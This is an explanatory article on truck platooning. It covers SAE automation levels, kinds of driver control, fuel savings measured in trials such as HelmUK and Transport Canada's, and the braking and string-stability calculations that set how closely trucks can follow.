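# Human control and efficiency in automated driving and vehicle convoys

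## Convoys, levels of automation and kinds of control

A platoon is a group of two or more vehicles that drive close together, linked by radio, while computers control the speed of every vehicle behind the first. Platooning is most likely to be used for trucks. In a foreword to Schirrer, Gratzer and colleagues' *Energy-Efficient and Semi-automated Truck Platooning* (2022), the consultant Richard Bishop traces the first trials to CHAUFFEUR, a European project of the late 1990s, and says road tests had covered well over 100,000 km by early 2021.

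A truck close behind another meets less air resistance, so it burns less fuel. Shorter gaps also take up less road. *Planning and Control Strategies for Truck Platooning* (Olivari, Carboni and colleagues, 2025), a review of 97 papers, also lists safety and easier working conditions among the expected benefits. If the following trucks need no driver, the haulier saves wages too. But a platoon takes some decisions away from the person at the wheel, who normally decides how close to drive, when to brake and which exit to take.

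### Three trucks on a motorway

Much of the public detail on how a platoon works comes from ENSEMBLE, a project co-funded by the European Union to let trucks of different makes drive together. *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) describes two designs. In a supported platoon, every truck has a driver who remains responsible for driving it. In a driverless-follower platoon (also written 1+N), a person drives the first truck and the others have no driver. The project built and demonstrated the supported platoon but only specified the driverless-follower version.

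*Platooning protocol definition and communication strategy* (Atanassow, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2022) specifies that each truck in a supported platoon broadcasts its position, speed, weight, current and predicted acceleration, and the slope of the road 20 times a second. At 80 km/h, a truck travels little more than a metre between messages. In a platoon of three, the second truck blocks the third truck's radar from detecting the first, so without radio the third truck could detect the first truck's braking only once the second had slowed as well. According to ENSEMBLE's slides, radio also gives a truck earlier notice of emergency braking by the truck directly ahead than onboard sensors can.

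The following trucks use these messages and their own sensors to hold a time gap, which is the number of seconds a vehicle needs to cover the distance to the one ahead. Ordinary adaptive cruise control holds the gap with sensors alone, while cooperative adaptive cruise control also uses radio messages. ENSEMBLE kept the minimum gap at 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, depending on the make of truck, or about 33 metres at 80 km/h. The platooning system brakes only moderately, at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. The driver or the truck's separate emergency braking system handles full emergency stops.

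All three drivers must steer and watch the road, though some trucks have steering assistance. The lead driver drives much as usual, with or without cruise control. The following drivers keep their feet off the pedals but choose the gap. In bad weather or on a steep descent, they must widen it or switch the system off.

Joining a convoy takes very little human effort. Suppose the third truck comes up behind the other two with its platooning function on. It receives a radio flag indicating that the truck in front will accept a follower. Its computer compares the length and satellite position in the message with what its own sensors detect, to confirm that the sender is the truck directly ahead, and then transmits a request. A positive reply carries encryption keys and a place in the line, and the third truck closes up if it needs to. The drivers do not have to confirm any of this, because by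 switching the function on they have already agreed to platoon with whichever truck turns up.

A driver can leave the platoon by pressing a button or touching the brake pedal. The truck signals its departure by radio, the gaps may widen, and the remaining trucks continue as a platoon. A driver can also steer out, for instance at an exit, and the computers detect that the platoon has split. If the lead truck leaves, the second truck becomes the leader. When a car cuts in between two trucks, the truck behind it uses its own sensors to drop back, and closes the gap again if the car leaves soon enough.

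### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

*J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. The standards organisation ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it has since listed for revision. The scale runs from 0 to 5. It is easier to use as a description of who must watch the road and who must act when the system fails than as a ranking of how clever the system is.

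| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one of the two | Person | Person |
| 2 | System does both | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

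The big steps are from level 2 to level 3, where the person may stop watching, and from level 3 to level 4, where the vehicle no longer depends on the person for safety. At level 3 the system can issue a takeover request, a signal that someone must resume driving. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* marks the second step by distinguishing trips on which a person may have to drive to stay safe from trips on which they may have to drive to reach their destination. Sleeping through the prompt could be fatal on the first kind of trip but would only leave the person stranded on the second.

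An automation level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one truck can operate at level 1 in the morning and level 4 in the afternoon. A level also assigns a role without guaranteeing that anyone performs it. According to SAE International, a driver who fails to monitor the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". "Level 2" on a specification sheet therefore means that someone ought to be watching, but whether anyone does so has to be tested by experiment.

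Engineers design every system from level 1 to level 4 for particular roads, weather, speeds and traffic, known as its operational design domain. In a supported platoon, which is level 1 or 2, the driver has to notice when these conditions no longer hold. In a driverless-follower platoon, the following trucks operate at level 4 and must detect this themselves, which is difficult. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* that a system may fail to recognise that it has left its domain, or may move in and out of it, for example where nobody has repainted the lane markings after roadworks.

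Willemsen and colleagues design the driverless followers for motorway runs of up to about four hours between freight depots, always behind a lead truck. A follower may not be capable of level 4 automation on its own, so if the platoon breaks up, it may have to stop on the hard shoulder or even in its lane.

### Three kinds of control

The levels describe duties, so they are a poor guide to how much say a person has over where the truck goes and how. The SAE text also lists "control" among its discouraged terms. A better tool for this purpose is the psychologist J. A. Michon's 1985 division of driving into three layers. Operational control covers steering and braking from moment to moment. Tactical control covers manoeuvres such as changing lane or letting another vehicle merge. Strategic control covers the route, timing and purpose of the trip.

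A driver can lose one of these kinds of control and keep another. The following driver in a supported platoon gives up the accelerator and routine braking, which are part of operational control, but still steers and decides the route and purpose of the trip. Tactical control is less clear, because the driver can still change lane or take an exit, but only by leaving the platoon. The lead driver sets the pace for everyone, although in ENSEMBLE, if one truck cannot exceed 85 km/h, the system sends that limit to the lead driver, who is then expected to slow down.

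The second truck in a driverless-follower platoon can also have a driver in it, since Willemsen and colleagues allow a truck with a driver to join from behind on the motorway. Once it has joined, its driver becomes a passenger whose only control is a button for leaving. Others take over the steering, braking, lane changes and route. The truck's computer steers and keeps the truck safe, while the lead driver picks the lane and the exit. A planner in an office may have chosen the route and the departure time before anyone got in.

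Calvert and colleagues give two hypothetical cases that distinguish the kinds of control. In one, three trucks approach a lane closure, with the following trucks steering themselves. The lead driver assumes that the system will change lane, loses confidence in it and swerves a few tens of metres before the cones. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the second truck to copy automatically, so it issues a takeover request with 1.5 seconds to go. Its driver has been monitoring as required but cannot react in time. The second truck hits the work zone, and the third follows it in. The drivers all agreed on the route, and the following drivers' plans were being carried out until they needed to steer and could not.

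In the opposite case, five highly automated trucks are heading for a seaport when the lead driver, worried about road closures, takes an earlier exit than planned. Some of the following drivers take the wheel, stay on the motorway and arrive on time. The rest do not notice the change and end up stuck in a suburb with their leader. Their employer blames them all because any of them could have steered away. In principle they could have, but the trucks were built to follow the leader's plan, and a following driver's plan had no effect unless that driver noticed the change and acted within moments.

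Being hypothetical, the cases cannot show how often such things would happen. The first also depends on automatic steering in the following trucks. With ENSEMBLE's basic supported platoon the drivers would have had their hands on the wheel, although with a trailer blocking much of the view ahead. What the cases do establish is that "control" covers two abilities, and that a design can protect either one while neglecting the other. A person may be able to intervene in time. A person may also have their choices followed without having to intervene. (Calvert and colleagues work from a theory called meaningful human control, which ties both to the question of who can answer for an accident.)

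### Where efficiency and control conflict

For a platoon, efficiency means using less fuel, fitting more vehicles on the same road, or paying for fewer hours of driving. Assessing the trade-off means comparing how much more efficient one design is than another, and which person loses which of the two abilities to achieve that gain.

Better information can make a convoy more efficient without taking any control away from the driver. If a radio is added to adaptive cruise control and the gap stays the same, the following driver gets earlier warning and has as much time to react as before. Braking waves also die down instead of growing as they travel back along the line, which helps traffic flow, as Connected Automated Driving notes of the ENSEMBLE design.

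Efficiency starts to conflict with human control when it is gained by cutting the time a driver has to react. ENSEMBLE first planned for trucks to follow at 0.8 seconds, roughly 18 metres at 80 km/h, with the driver still responsible. A safety analysis put that combination in the most demanding class of the industry's safety standard, because a driver can do little as a backup at that distance and the equipment would have to be dependable enough to make up for that. The project then went back to gaps of about 1.5 seconds where a driver is responsible, and reserved short gaps for following trucks that need no driver. In simulations, the gaps for these driverless trucks ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 seconds on dry roads, depending on the brakes of both the truck ahead and the one following.

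Intermediate designs are awkward because the person still has a duty to intervene but no longer has the time to do it. The trade-off between savings and control is therefore not smooth.

Savings on a following driver's wages are different because they require that driver to be absent, or free to rest or do other work. Either way, nobody in the truck is ready to brake, whatever the gap between trucks. The lead truck still has a driver, which Bishop considers the commercial appeal of the design. A human at the front can handle situations that a driverless truck might not manage on its own, such as dealing with the police.

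Platooning also puts pressure on the second ability, having one's choices followed, because trucks may have to fit their timetables to one another. Olivari and colleagues distinguish platoons that planners schedule before departure, platoons that form in real time, and opportunistic platoons, which form when trucks happen to meet. Opportunistic platooning requires no one to wait. Scheduling can arrange more meetings, but some drivers must then leave at a set time or slow down so that others can catch up. In ENSEMBLE's design, the matching service only recommends a meeting point and time, but a company could make them mandatory without changing the trucks or software.

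Anyone who sets up a platoon, or has to approve one, therefore faces a string of decisions. They come in roughly this order, because each limits the ones after it:

1. Whether the saving, measured on real roads, is large enough to bother with.
2. How close the trucks should drive. This fixes how many seconds a person would have.
3. What the following drivers do: steer, supervise, rest, or stay at home.
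4. When a driver must take over, and how long to allow for it.
5. How to keep drivers fit to intervene after hours in which nothing has happened.
6. What a truck does by itself if it cannot go on and nobody is at the wheel.
7. Who picks the route, the speed and the partners, and whether a driver may refuse.
8. Who is responsible when the convoy does something that none of its drivers chose.

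## Measuring what a convoy saves

Air resistance accounts for roughly half the fuel that a heavy truck burns on the motorway. A 20% drop in resistance therefore cuts fuel use by about 10% if nothing else changes, according to a rule of thumb in *Experimental Fuel Consumption Results from a Heterogeneous Four-Truck Platoon* (Stegner, Ward and colleagues, 2021). Tyres, hills, the gearbox and the air conditioning use the rest of the fuel, and driving in a convoy doesn't reduce that share.

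### How one truck shelters another

A moving truck pulls air along behind it. A second truck driving in that wake meets air already moving in its direction, so there is less pressure on its front. Borhan (2022), in *Advancing Platooning with ADAS (Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems) Control Integration and Assessment*, also describes a weaker effect on the truck ahead. Air piles up in front of the following truck, and if the two are close enough, the high pressure pushes on the back of the truck ahead. A truck in the middle of a convoy benefits from both effects.

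The push on the leader fades quickly with distance, but the shelter behind a truck extends a long way. Borhan, who led a platooning project at the engine maker Cummins, summarises earlier wind-tunnel and track studies of three-truck platoons. The leader saves about 10% at a gap of 4 metres and nothing at gaps of about 20 metres or more. The middle truck saves about 17% at 4 metres and still saves about 6% at 87 metres. The last truck does best at 10 to 20 metres, where it may save 13%. It saves slightly less at shorter gaps and about 8% at 87 metres.

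At 105 km/h, a gap of 87 metres is three seconds, longer than the two seconds that Britain's Highway Code recommends to ordinary drivers. A following truck can therefore get a good part of its saving at this distance, without a radio link and without reducing anyone's time to react. The case for shorter gaps rests on the extra fuel saved by driving closer than 87 metres.

### What trucks saved on test tracks

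In 2014 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested two trucks in convoy, with a third driving separately for comparison. NREL's *Truck Platooning Testing* gives fuel savings of up to 5.3% for the lead truck and 9.7% for the one behind.

A larger test followed in Quebec in October 2016 (U.S. DOT, *Class-8 trucks with standard-trailers net a fuel savings*, 2018). Transport Canada's *Fuel Economy Testing of a Three-Vehicle Truck Platooning System* describes three identical trucks with cooperative adaptive cruise control from the University of California, Berkeley. The testers weighed the fuel each truck used and ran a fourth truck on its own to correct for wind and temperature. At gaps of 17 to 43 metres, the platoon used 5.2 to 7.8% less fuel overall than the trucks did separately. The leader saved about 1% at the shortest gap in some conditions and nothing measurable at gaps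 of 26 metres or more. The last truck saved about 3 percentage points more than the middle one.

With standard trailers, the fuel saving fell as the gap widened to about 22 metres, then levelled off at around 5.2%. At the test's top speed of 105 km/h, a 22-metre gap gives a driver about 0.75 seconds and a 43-metre gap about 1.5 seconds. Doubling the driver's time over that range therefore did not measurably increase fuel use. With streamlined trailers, the saving kept falling until about 34 metres, but it started 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher. Streamlining and platooning together saved up to 14.2%. The saving was 1.6 points greater with empty trailers than with loaded ones, and did not differ significantly between 89 and 105 km/h.

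People steered these trucks, and drivers who wander within their lane might lose some of the shelter. If they did, a platoon might need automatic steering to reach its full saving. Lammert, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Lateral Alignment on the Energy Savings of a Truck Platoon*, tested this with two trucks on a Quebec track. A dashboard display helped the following driver stay 0.65 or 1.3 metres to one side of the leader on the straights. The offset reduced the saving by up to 4 percentage points, although the larger offset did not consistently reduce it more. A driver who drifts around the middle of the lane is out of line only part of the time, so ordinary steering probably reduces the saving by less.

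In the same test, the following truck saved 6 to 10 percentage points more on the straights than on the banked curves, where tractor and trailer bend out of line. In this respect, an oval track might understate the savings on a real motorway.

By contrast, Stegner and colleagues' own test of four dissimilar trucks, one of them armoured, measured savings of 6 to 8% for the whole platoon at 72 km/h. But each truck amplified the speed changes of the truck in front, so swings in fuel use grew towards the back of the line. This matters little at a constant speed on an empty track, but much more in traffic.

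### Three trucks on the M5 and M6

The first trial of truck platooning on British roads produced a much smaller number. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes three trucks that drove between Avonmouth and Stafford, 109 miles each way, and covered over 12,000 miles in all. On platooning days they drove 0.8 seconds apart, or 19 metres at their cruising speed of 85 km/h. On the other days they kept the same order but usually drove 1.6 seconds apart on ordinary adaptive cruise control. The drivers steered throughout. The front truck carried 22.5 tonnes, the second carried 9.2 tonnes and the third was empty, which reflects the typical mix of loads in Britain.

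Platooning saved 0.5%, which the analysts could not distinguish from no saving at all.

Junctions were the main reason, because a driver joining a motorway needs a space in the nearside lane, and three trucks 19 metres apart do not leave one. TRL, the research company that ran the trial, considered letting its drivers judge each junction, but rejected the idea because at most junctions they would have decided too late to open a safe gap. Widening the gap slightly every time would still have left merging drivers at risk. TRL therefore decided in advance which junctions the platoon could pass intact. It calculated merging speeds to narrow the 60 junctions on the round trip to 15, then kept six after checking sight lines, hard shoulders and awkward layouts and asking traffic officers. The drivers had to break up the platoon before the other 54.

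With a gap of 1.6 seconds, the trucks passed all 60 without widening it. The short gap was meant to save fuel, but it also made the break-ups necessary. Each break-up used extra fuel because the following trucks had to accelerate to close up again. A platoon had to hold together for about 100 to 120 seconds to save that much fuel. Most spells of platooning lasted less than two minutes, so many ended at about the point where the savings matched the extra fuel used.

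On the M5, the trucks spent 46.7% of their driving time in formation and another 6.8% closing up. National Highways quotes the total, 53.5%. On the M6, which has closer junctions and heavier traffic, the trucks spent only 13.6% of their driving time in formation.

The 0.5% comes from the M5 alone. Over the whole route, the trucks used 1.6% less fuel on platooning days, but most of that difference arose on the M6, where they hardly platooned and where traffic had been slower on the comparison days. All three trucks also gained about equally, whereas platooning would not have reduced air resistance equally for all of them. National Highways therefore treated the M5 as the better guide, and then used parts of the data to estimate what platooning could save with fewer interruptions.

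| Conditions | Time in formation or closing up | Saving against ordinary adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| M5 as driven | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| M5 without the stretches around break-up junctions | 74.7% | 2.5% (statistical model) |
| Uninterrupted platooning at cruising speed | 100% | 4.1% |

In the uninterrupted case, the leader saved 1.6%, the second truck 5.9% and the third 6.2%. This estimate is less certain than the others because it does not compare the same stretches of road, and it is best treated as an upper limit. Fewer interruptions seem to help in practice. The German EDDI trial, which ran at night and broke up its two-truck platoon much less often, reported savings of 3 to 4% for the following truck.

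### Compared with what?

HelmUK's figures also look small because National Highways compared the platoon with trucks that were already following one another, while most track tests compare it with a truck driving alone. In a preparatory test on open roads, the three HelmUK trucks used 2.9% less fuel following one another on ordinary adaptive cruise control than driving alone. The leader saved 0.4%, the second truck 3.5% and the third 5.1%. If uninterrupted platooning saves another 4.1% of the remaining fuel, the total saving is about 7%. That is well within Transport Canada's range, so the British trucks seem to have had much the same aerodynamic benefit as the Canadian ones.

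The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A haulier whose trucks now travel separately could save about 7% in ideal conditions by sending them out together and platooning them. But once the trucks travel together, standard adaptive cruise control could provide the first 2.9%. It is the better baseline for weighing savings against a driver's control, because comparing platooning with it isolates what the shorter gap adds.

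### Hills, traffic and the lead driver

Cummins and its partners ran two- and three-truck platoons on a 329-mile round trip through Indiana, at a gap of 0.6 seconds. Their savings were higher than HelmUK's, as expected from a comparison with trucks driving alone. Borhan reports savings of 6.54% for three trucks on a test track and 2.18% for two trucks on the highway. When the lead truck used eco-driving software, which anticipates hills and lets the truck coast, the highway saving rose to 4.55% for two trucks and 3.70% for three.

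Only part of that saving came from platooning. In the three-truck highway test, the leader saved 7.06% and the last truck only 1.38%, the reverse of what shelter from the wind would produce. The leader had saved 1.81% on the track without the eco-driving software, so most of its gain on the road must have come from that software, which could also help a truck driving alone. The 2.18% is therefore a cleaner measure of the convoy's own contribution.

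Between 20 and 30% of the route was unsuitable for platooning on any given day, mostly because of traffic, roadworks and ramps. Faults in the platooning system accounted for very little of the lost distance, and hills were a bigger problem. A following truck would drop back on a climb, lose some of its shelter from the wind, and then burn fuel to catch up. Going downhill, it met less air resistance than the leader and had to brake to avoid going too fast. The system wasted energy by rigidly holding its target gap. Researchers at Clemson University wrote a controller that looks further ahead and makes the leading trucks slow down for one that can't keep up. In a road demonstration, it kept the platoon from splitting.

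Borhan found that the lead driver also significantly affected the result, especially when that driver did not use cruise control consistently. Part of the saving in Indiana therefore depended on the lead driver, the only person who still had full control of the speed, handing that control to software.

Much higher fuel savings have since come from Ohio, where two platooning trucks began hauling freight between Columbus and Indianapolis in April 2025. CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project* (2025) reports nearly 50 deliveries by August. According to DriveOhio's *Driving Change* (2025), the trucks platooned for almost half the distance of their trips. They averaged 8.88 miles per gallon when platooning and 7.86 when not, which works out to 11.5% less fuel per mile when platooning.

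This difference cannot all be credited to the convoy. It is larger than any saving Transport Canada measured for a whole platoon without streamlined trailers. Trucks tend to platoon on open road and separate for ramps, roadworks and heavy traffic, where they would burn more fuel per mile anyway. HelmUK's M6 results show that traffic can easily produce a saving that platooning did not cause. An earlier Ohio deployment provides even weaker evidence. EASE Logistics' *Ohio Deployments of Automated Vehicles Highlight Unique Considerations for Rural Environments* estimates a saving of about 10%, but nobody collected official fuel data. That pair of trucks platooned for 11,000 of its 44,000 miles.

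The Ohio and Indiana project added three more trucks in March 2026. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) lists automatic emergency braking and lane keeping among their equipment. Both are aids for single trucks, so the new trucks may not add much to the evidence on convoys.

### From a track figure to a year's fuel

To estimate how much fuel a haulier would save, the percentage saving measured on a track has to be multiplied by the share of driving done in a platoon. FreightWaves' *NACFE* (2026) gives the average for US heavy trucks as 7 miles per gallon, or about 34 litres per 100 km. At that rate, a truck that covers 117,500 km a year, the distance National Highways uses in its calculations, burns roughly 39,500 litres a year.

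A fuel saving of 6.5%, the middle of Transport Canada's range, would be 2,570 litres. But hauliers told the HelmUK researchers that on average only 72% of their operations used major roads suitable for platooning, and the trial trucks were in formation 46.7% of the time on the M5. Multiplying the two percentages puts trucks in formation for about a third of their operations.

| Assumption | Litres saved per truck per year |
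|---|---|
| 6.5% saving, always in a platoon | 2,570 |
| 6.5% saving, in a platoon for a third of the distance | 860 |
| 4.1% saving against ordinary adaptive cruise control, same share | 540 |
| 0.5% saving as measured on the M5, over 72% of the distance | 140 |

Multiplying a saving by the share of time it applies can overestimate the overall saving. On the M5, a 4.1% saving for 46.7% of the time should have produced 1.9% overall, but National Highways measured 0.5%. Closing up after each junction probably accounts for much of the difference, though some of it may be chance because the measured saving is so close to zero.

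NREL's *Truck Platooning* makes a similar calculation for the United States, using 3 million miles of driving data. It estimates that heavy trucks could drive about 65% of their miles in a platoon, which would cut total fuel use by 4%. Borhan cites a lower estimate, 55.7% of miles, that accounts for whether partner trucks are available. Even trucks with a partner on the same road still have to pass through junctions.

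National Highways also estimated whether a haulier would recover its costs. It put the cost of equipment, training and a matching service at about £3,000 per truck. If three trucks platooned on half their trips and saved 2.6%, on a network where junctions no longer forced them apart, they would save about £8,550 in total over ten years, less than the £9,000 outlay. With dedicated lanes, a 4.1% saving and nearly all trips in a platoon, they would recover the outlay in a little over two years, but the lanes would also cost money.

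Most hauliers said they would want a saving of at least 5%, though some with more than 200 vehicles would consider 2 to 5%. Hauliers also worried about the cost of rescheduling deliveries so that trucks could meet, which the calculation leaves out. The truck in front saves almost nothing, so a haulier has little reason to lead a competitor's trucks unless the competitor pays.

On English motorways, each extra truck roughly halves the number of junctions a platoon can pass intact, so longer platoons would not solve the problem. National Highways considered using traffic lights on slip roads to hold back joining traffic until a platoon had passed. This would protect the haulier's saving by taking some control away from drivers outside the convoy, who would lose time and burn fuel while waiting. Running platoons at night looked like a cheaper way to reduce the conflict with joining traffic.

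Its main, more modest recommendation was that manufacturers could fit radio-linked cruise control and braking as driver assistance and keep the gap to at least about 1.4 seconds. The trucks would then get the earlier warning without having to separate at junctions. They would lose most of the extra fuel saving, but that had been close to zero on the M5.

### Room on the road, and wear

Shorter gaps should also let a road carry more trucks. At HelmUK's speed and gap, a platoon of three 16.5-metre trucks takes up about 88 metres of lane, against about 125 metres on ordinary adaptive cruise control. A lane filled entirely with such platoons, 38 metres apart, would carry about 30% more trucks an hour. Real lanes also carry cars and unequipped trucks, so the gain would be smaller and would depend on how many trucks took part.

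Beyond this kind of arithmetic, research on platooning relies largely on simulation and optimisation, according to Olivari and colleagues. In one simulation they describe, other drivers found it harder to overtake a platoon when the gaps inside it were short. On the road, National Highways detected no effect on traffic speeds or flows at the junctions that HelmUK's platoon passed intact. A single convoy of three trucks was unlikely to show a gain in capacity, but it did not visibly disrupt the traffic either.

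Platooning also may not add capacity where people need it. Heavy traffic was one of the things that kept the trucks from platooning on the M6. At night, when they could platoon most freely, the motorway already has spare capacity.

Platoons may also wear out the road faster. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Truck platooning reshapes greenhouse gas emissions of the integrated vehicle-road infrastructure system*, modelled 1,457 road sections across North America. They estimated that more frequent maintenance would raise emissions from the roads themselves by 27.9%. The trucks' lower fuel use would more than offset this, cutting the combined emissions of trucks and roads by 5.1%. However, car users and road agencies would face extra costs.

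Road damage depends partly on whether the steering is automated. Trucks that follow exactly the same wheel tracks are likely to form ruts sooner, and National Highways estimated that a 10 to 20% shorter road life would raise maintenance costs by 12 to 27%. It expected little extra wear from platoons in mixed traffic, and saw no reason to expect HelmUK's trucks to line up more closely than ordinary ones, since their drivers were steering. Automating the steering to recover the fuel lost through poor alignment would also concentrate the load on the same two strips of asphalt.

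## Choosing the gap between vehicles

In Transport Canada's tests with standard trailers, shortening the gap saved extra fuel only below about 22 metres, the distance a truck covers in one second at 80 km/h. Whether a truck can safely drive less than a second behind another depends mainly on what happens when the truck in front stops suddenly.

### Room for a sudden stop

Suppose two trucks are travelling at the same speed, v, and the front one brakes as hard as it can. The truck behind carries on at full speed for t seconds, until its driver or computer applies the brakes, and covers v·t metres in that time. Once it is braking, a truck needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is its braking rate. The gap therefore has to cover the follower's delay plus any difference between the two stopping distances:

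smallest gap = v·t + (v²/2) × (1/a_follower − 1/a_leader)

The formula holds when the follower brakes no harder than the leader. The follower is then moving faster than the leader until it stops, so the trucks are closest when both have stopped. At the calculated gap they would stop just touching, so a real system would add a margin.

If two trucks are travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres a second, and the front one brakes at 6 m/s² while the one behind brakes at 5 m/s², the rear truck needs just over 8 metres more to stop. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons*, a simulation study from 2025, uses 5 m/s² as the limit for loaded trucks. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels another 33 metres before braking, and so needs a gap of about 41.6 metres, or 1.9 seconds. With a radio link that has a delay of 0.15 seconds, the rear truck travels only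 about 3 metres before braking and needs a gap of about 11.6 metres, or 0.52 seconds.

Air brakes also take a moment to build up pressure. If both trucks' brakes take equally long, the delays cancel out, provided the front truck sends its radio message when the driver presses the brake pedal rather than when the truck starts to slow.

A driver following at 0.8 seconds, the gap that HelmUK used, would be 17.8 metres behind at this speed. Subtracting the 8 metres for weaker brakes leaves enough distance for a delay of 0.43 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would hit the truck in front while travelling about 37 km/h faster than it. Paying closer attention would not help much, because the trailer ahead hides whatever the leader is braking for. ENSEMBLE's early survey of the field, *Requirements Review from EU projects* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2018), concluded that a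 platooning system with short gaps cannot rely on the driver as a fallback and must handle failures and hazards itself.

Even at the 1.5-second gap that ENSEMBLE later chose, a driver with these brakes would have only 1.1 seconds to react and would still depend on the radio warning or the truck's own emergency braking. A two-second gap would give the driver 1.6 seconds.

### Brakes matter more than radio

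Unequal brakes account for about 70% of the 11.6 metres that the radio-linked truck needs. A faster radio could save at most 3 metres, and doubling the radio delay would add 3 metres. But if the follower could brake at only 4.5 m/s², 10% less than expected, it would need another 5.5 metres. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) likewise attributes the real lower limit on spacing to differences in brakes and tyre grip, although its experimenters had too few vehicles to test this on the road.

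The part of the gap that covers unequal brakes also grows with the square of the speed, and it doubles if a slippery road halves both trucks' braking. The trucks in the example would need 19.8 metres there, or 0.89 seconds. A gap fixed in seconds is therefore safer in some conditions than in others, even though it lengthens with speed.

The easiest remedy is to put the truck with the weakest brakes in front. If the two trucks in the example swap places, the rear truck soon slows more sharply than the one ahead, and with the radio link the gap shrinks by only about 0.3 metres before it starts to widen again. The formula does not apply here because the trucks are closest while both are still moving. A human driver would still need a gap of about 25 metres, mostly to cover reaction time.

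Trucks that meet by chance rarely arrive in order of braking power. In ENSEMBLE's design a truck joins from behind, so a newcomer with poor brakes ends up in the worst place, behind trucks that can stop faster. It can stay further back, or the trucks can change places on the motorway, which takes extra lane changes. Putting the weakest brakes first also has a drawback, because the lead truck has to stop for whatever is on the road.

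Another remedy is for the front truck to brake no harder than the truck with the weakest brakes behind it. In the example, this would remove the 8 metres from the gap but add 8 metres to the front truck's stopping distance. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) shows the same conflict in simulated platoons whose vehicles started 18.3 metres apart and lost some of their radio messages. The harder the leader braked, the sooner it stopped and the closer the others came to hitting one another. Limiting the leader's braking would protect the followers by taking some operational control from the lead driver in an emergency, when the driver most needs it.

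Choosing a gap this way requires knowing how hard each truck can brake. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) calculates a safe distance by explicitly assuming that the vehicle in front never brakes harder than its claimed maximum. That figure can go out of date because tyre wear and the road surface both affect braking. The true maximum is difficult to measure on the move because ordinary motorway braking is gentle. It shows how the brakes respond to light pressure, but not how hard the truck can brake before its tyres start to slide.

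A cautious designer would therefore assume good brakes in front and poor ones behind. If the truck ahead brakes at 7 m/s² and the radio-linked truck behind it at 4.5 m/s², the second truck needs a gap of about 23 metres, or just over a second. Transport Canada found that driving closer saved no extra fuel in that range. Without reliable knowledge of the brakes, the radio link may therefore not allow a gap short enough to save more fuel.

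The calculation extends to longer convoys. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) derives conditions under which a whole platoon is safe if each vehicle is safe behind the one directly ahead. It counts a gap as unsafe even before braking starts if the two vehicles would come too close when both brake as hard as they can.

### When small speed changes grow

Most speed changes in a convoy are small. When the lead truck loses a few km/h on a hill, the second truck slows in response, and the change passes down the line. Engineers call the line string stable if such changes never grow as they pass from truck to truck. The four dissimilar trucks that Stegner and colleagues tested were not string stable.

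To test for it, engineers look at the error in each truck's gap, which is the difference between the actual gap and the one the computer is aiming for. They break a disturbance into oscillations of different frequencies, ω, and calculate the factor H(ω) by which each oscillation grows or shrinks from one truck to the next. The line is string stable if

|H(ω)| ≤ 1 for every ω.

A factor of 1.1 at a single frequency would make that oscillation 2.6 times as large after ten trucks.

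What limits the gap here is the lag, τ, between the computer's command and the truck's response. Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, give 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for cars and expect heavy vehicles to be slower. In a typical controller, the truck copies a fraction k of the acceleration that the truck ahead reports by radio. It also corrects any difference in speed, with strength k_v, and any error in the gap, with strength k_p. If h is the time gap, the truck's total response to its own speed is c = k_v + h·k_p. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, reduce string stability to two requirements:

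c ≤ (1 − k²)/(2τ)

c² ≥ k_v² + 2k_p(1 − k)

The first stops a slow-acting truck from correcting so strongly that it overshoots. The second makes the correction strong enough for gradual speed changes to fade. Settings that satisfy both exist only if

h > 2τ/(1 + k).

Without radio, k is zero and the gap must be more than twice the lag. Radio lets k approach 1, which at best halves this minimum gap. Also receiving signals from the truck two places ahead allows an even shorter gap. But a radio delay lengthens the smallest stable gap, according to the formula that Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024) derive in *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles*. The table applies these results to trucks with a lag of 0.5 seconds.

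| What the truck's computer receives | Smallest stable gap | At 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 1.00 s | 22 m |
| Radio from the truck ahead, no delay (k = 0.5) | 0.67 s | 15 m |
| The same, with a delay of 0.15 s | 0.77 s | 17 m |
| Radio from two trucks ahead, no delay (k = 0.25 for each) | 0.44 s | 10 m |

Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla also use a lag of 0.5 seconds in their truck example in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2018). They mention a colleague who saw three trucks become string unstable at about 0.35 seconds without a radio link, as the theory predicts.

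A designer has to satisfy both calculations and so must use the larger gap. On a dry road, the radio-linked truck in the earlier example needs a gap of 0.52 seconds to stop safely but 0.77 seconds to keep the line stable. On the slippery road it needs 0.89 seconds to stop safely, so braking again determines the gap.

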